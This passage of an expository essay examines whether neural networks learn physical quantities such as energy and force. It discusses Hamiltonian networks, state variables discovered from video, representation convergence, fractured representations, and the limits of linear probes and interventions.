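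Later work found that such networks are less reliable than the algebra suggests, because no network fits its data exactly. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, point out that the network always conserves its own H, whether or not H is the true energy. Training checks only the slopes of H, and small errors in slope add up. If every slope is wrong by 0.01, H is wrong by 0.1 after ten units of distance. Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than ordinary networks that predicted motion equally well.

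Gruver and colleagues trace most of the Hamiltonian networks' success to a simpler feature. These networks are often built so that velocity sets the rate at which position changes, and forces change only the velocity. Ordinary networks given this feature did about as well on many systems. The Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage on chains of pendulums described by the angles of their joints. For these chains, the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formula for the motion, so it is easier to learn the energy and work out the motion from it. This may be the best reason to expect a learner to find energy without help, though the researchers built energy into the networks in these experiments.

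A network can also miss fine detail in the energy that matters a great deal for the motion. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, demonstrate this by adding a ripple to the energy of a chain of masses:

(a/k)(1 − cos ks).

The ripple's force is a sin(ks), where s is the stretch between two neighbours. With a = 0.5 and k = 100, the ripple never adds more than 0.01 to the energy, but its force reaches 0.5. Networks tend to learn smooth patterns first, so they easily miss such ripples. Li and colleagues got better results, including at energies outside the training range, by having the network add up many small contributions from neighbouring parts. This again works because they knew how the parts of such a chain contribute to its energy.

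Networks that simulate atoms usually calculate an energy first and derive the forces from it, but some newer ones predict the forces directly because it is faster. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) tests whether such networks learn to conserve energy from the data. It finds that they do not do so reliably, and recommends using directly predicted forces only together with forces derived from an energy. If forces don't come from any energy, a simulation can produce the perpetual motion that Helmholtz ruled out. So a network can predict forces well enough to be useful without representing an energy.

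### Networks that choose their own variables

In all these experiments on energy except one with images of a pendulum, the researchers gave the network positions and momenta or something similar. Boyuan Chen and colleagues, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2022, started from video. Their method has two stages:

1. A network learns to predict the next frames of a video from the current ones, and has to squeeze what it uses through a narrow middle layer. The researchers estimate from this layer how many independent numbers the system needs.
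2. A second network compresses the middle layer into that many numbers, which they call neural state variables.

Physicists describe a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, with two angles and the speeds at which they change. Chen's group estimated from video that describing it takes about 4.7 numbers, which they rounded to four. Two of the network's variables seemed to correspond loosely to the angles. The group could not match the other two to any familiar quantity, although the four together predicted the video well. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) extends the method so that the variables change smoothly over time, which makes it possible to write a rule for how they change.

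A network's variables can be unfamiliar without being wrong. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network trained on gravitational motion learned mixtures of distance (r) and velocity (v). Suppose that one of its variables is r + v and the other is r − v. Half their sum is r and half their difference is v, so they contain the same information as the textbook pair. A physicist may still prefer r and v because she can measure them separately and use them in other problems, but training a network on only one problem does not favor them.

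We therefore can't count on two successful networks to use the same variables, though networks trained on large amounts of data often turn out rather similar. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly sixty networks trained on molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, networks that performed better had more similar representations, as did the vision and language networks behind the Platonic hypothesis. On very different structures, nearly all the networks had similar representations because they had lost most of the information that distinguished one structure from another. Agreement between networks is thus weak evidence that they track the world unless they also predict correctly.

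### Right answers from a tangled network

Correct predictions don't guarantee well-organised representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other.

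Kumar's group compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The group then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures, and the results looked practically identical. But changing one weight in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed sensible, whereas changing a weight in the trained network usually warped the picture.

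The bred networks came from a process more like natural selection, with human taste as the environment. Their representations may be better organised because of selection, or because the visitors had no fixed picture in mind, whereas the trained networks had to copy one. It is also uncertain how far results from a few tiny networks apply to large ones, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge by calling their claim a hypothesis. The experiment does show that two networks can give the same output and still respond quite differently to a change inside them.

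### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a quantity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a network trained on the spring represents only H², and that the energies in the data are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, as in the experiment by Greydanus and colleagues. Over that range, H² rises almost in a straight line with H, so a linear probe for H would reach an R² of about 0.97 even though the network doesn't represent H in that form. If the spring's energy were 3, the same probe would give about 7.5.

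A researcher also has to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues admit. They could probe for force because Newton had already thought of it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may represent the quantity in a way that a linear probe can't detect. In Othello, for instance, other researchers found that linear probes are better at detecting whether a piece belongs to the player about to move than whether it is black.

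A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information, which may be only a by-product, like the redness of blood. Vafa and colleagues similarly point out that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe can't show which one the network relies on.

To test that, researchers can change the activations. In 2023 Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and others altered an Othello network's activations so that their probe decoded a different board. The network's predicted moves mostly changed to ones that would be legal on the new board, so it was using those activations to choose moves. This is compatible with Vafa's results, because a network can use a representation for the task it was trained on and still not generalise from it when it learns another task.

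Intervening in the world tests more directly whether a representation tracks it. Useful interventions separate a feature from whatever normally goes with it, as replacing iron with carbon did for the muon. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ under intervention. More data of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

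We can apply this test to Liu's two-position network without running it. Every planet in its training data orbited a sun of the same mass. If that mass doubled, a planet could still pass through the same two positions, but the sun would pull it twice as hard. The network would receive the same inputs, so it would predict the same pull. It tracks the force when the distance changes, but not when the sun's mass changes.
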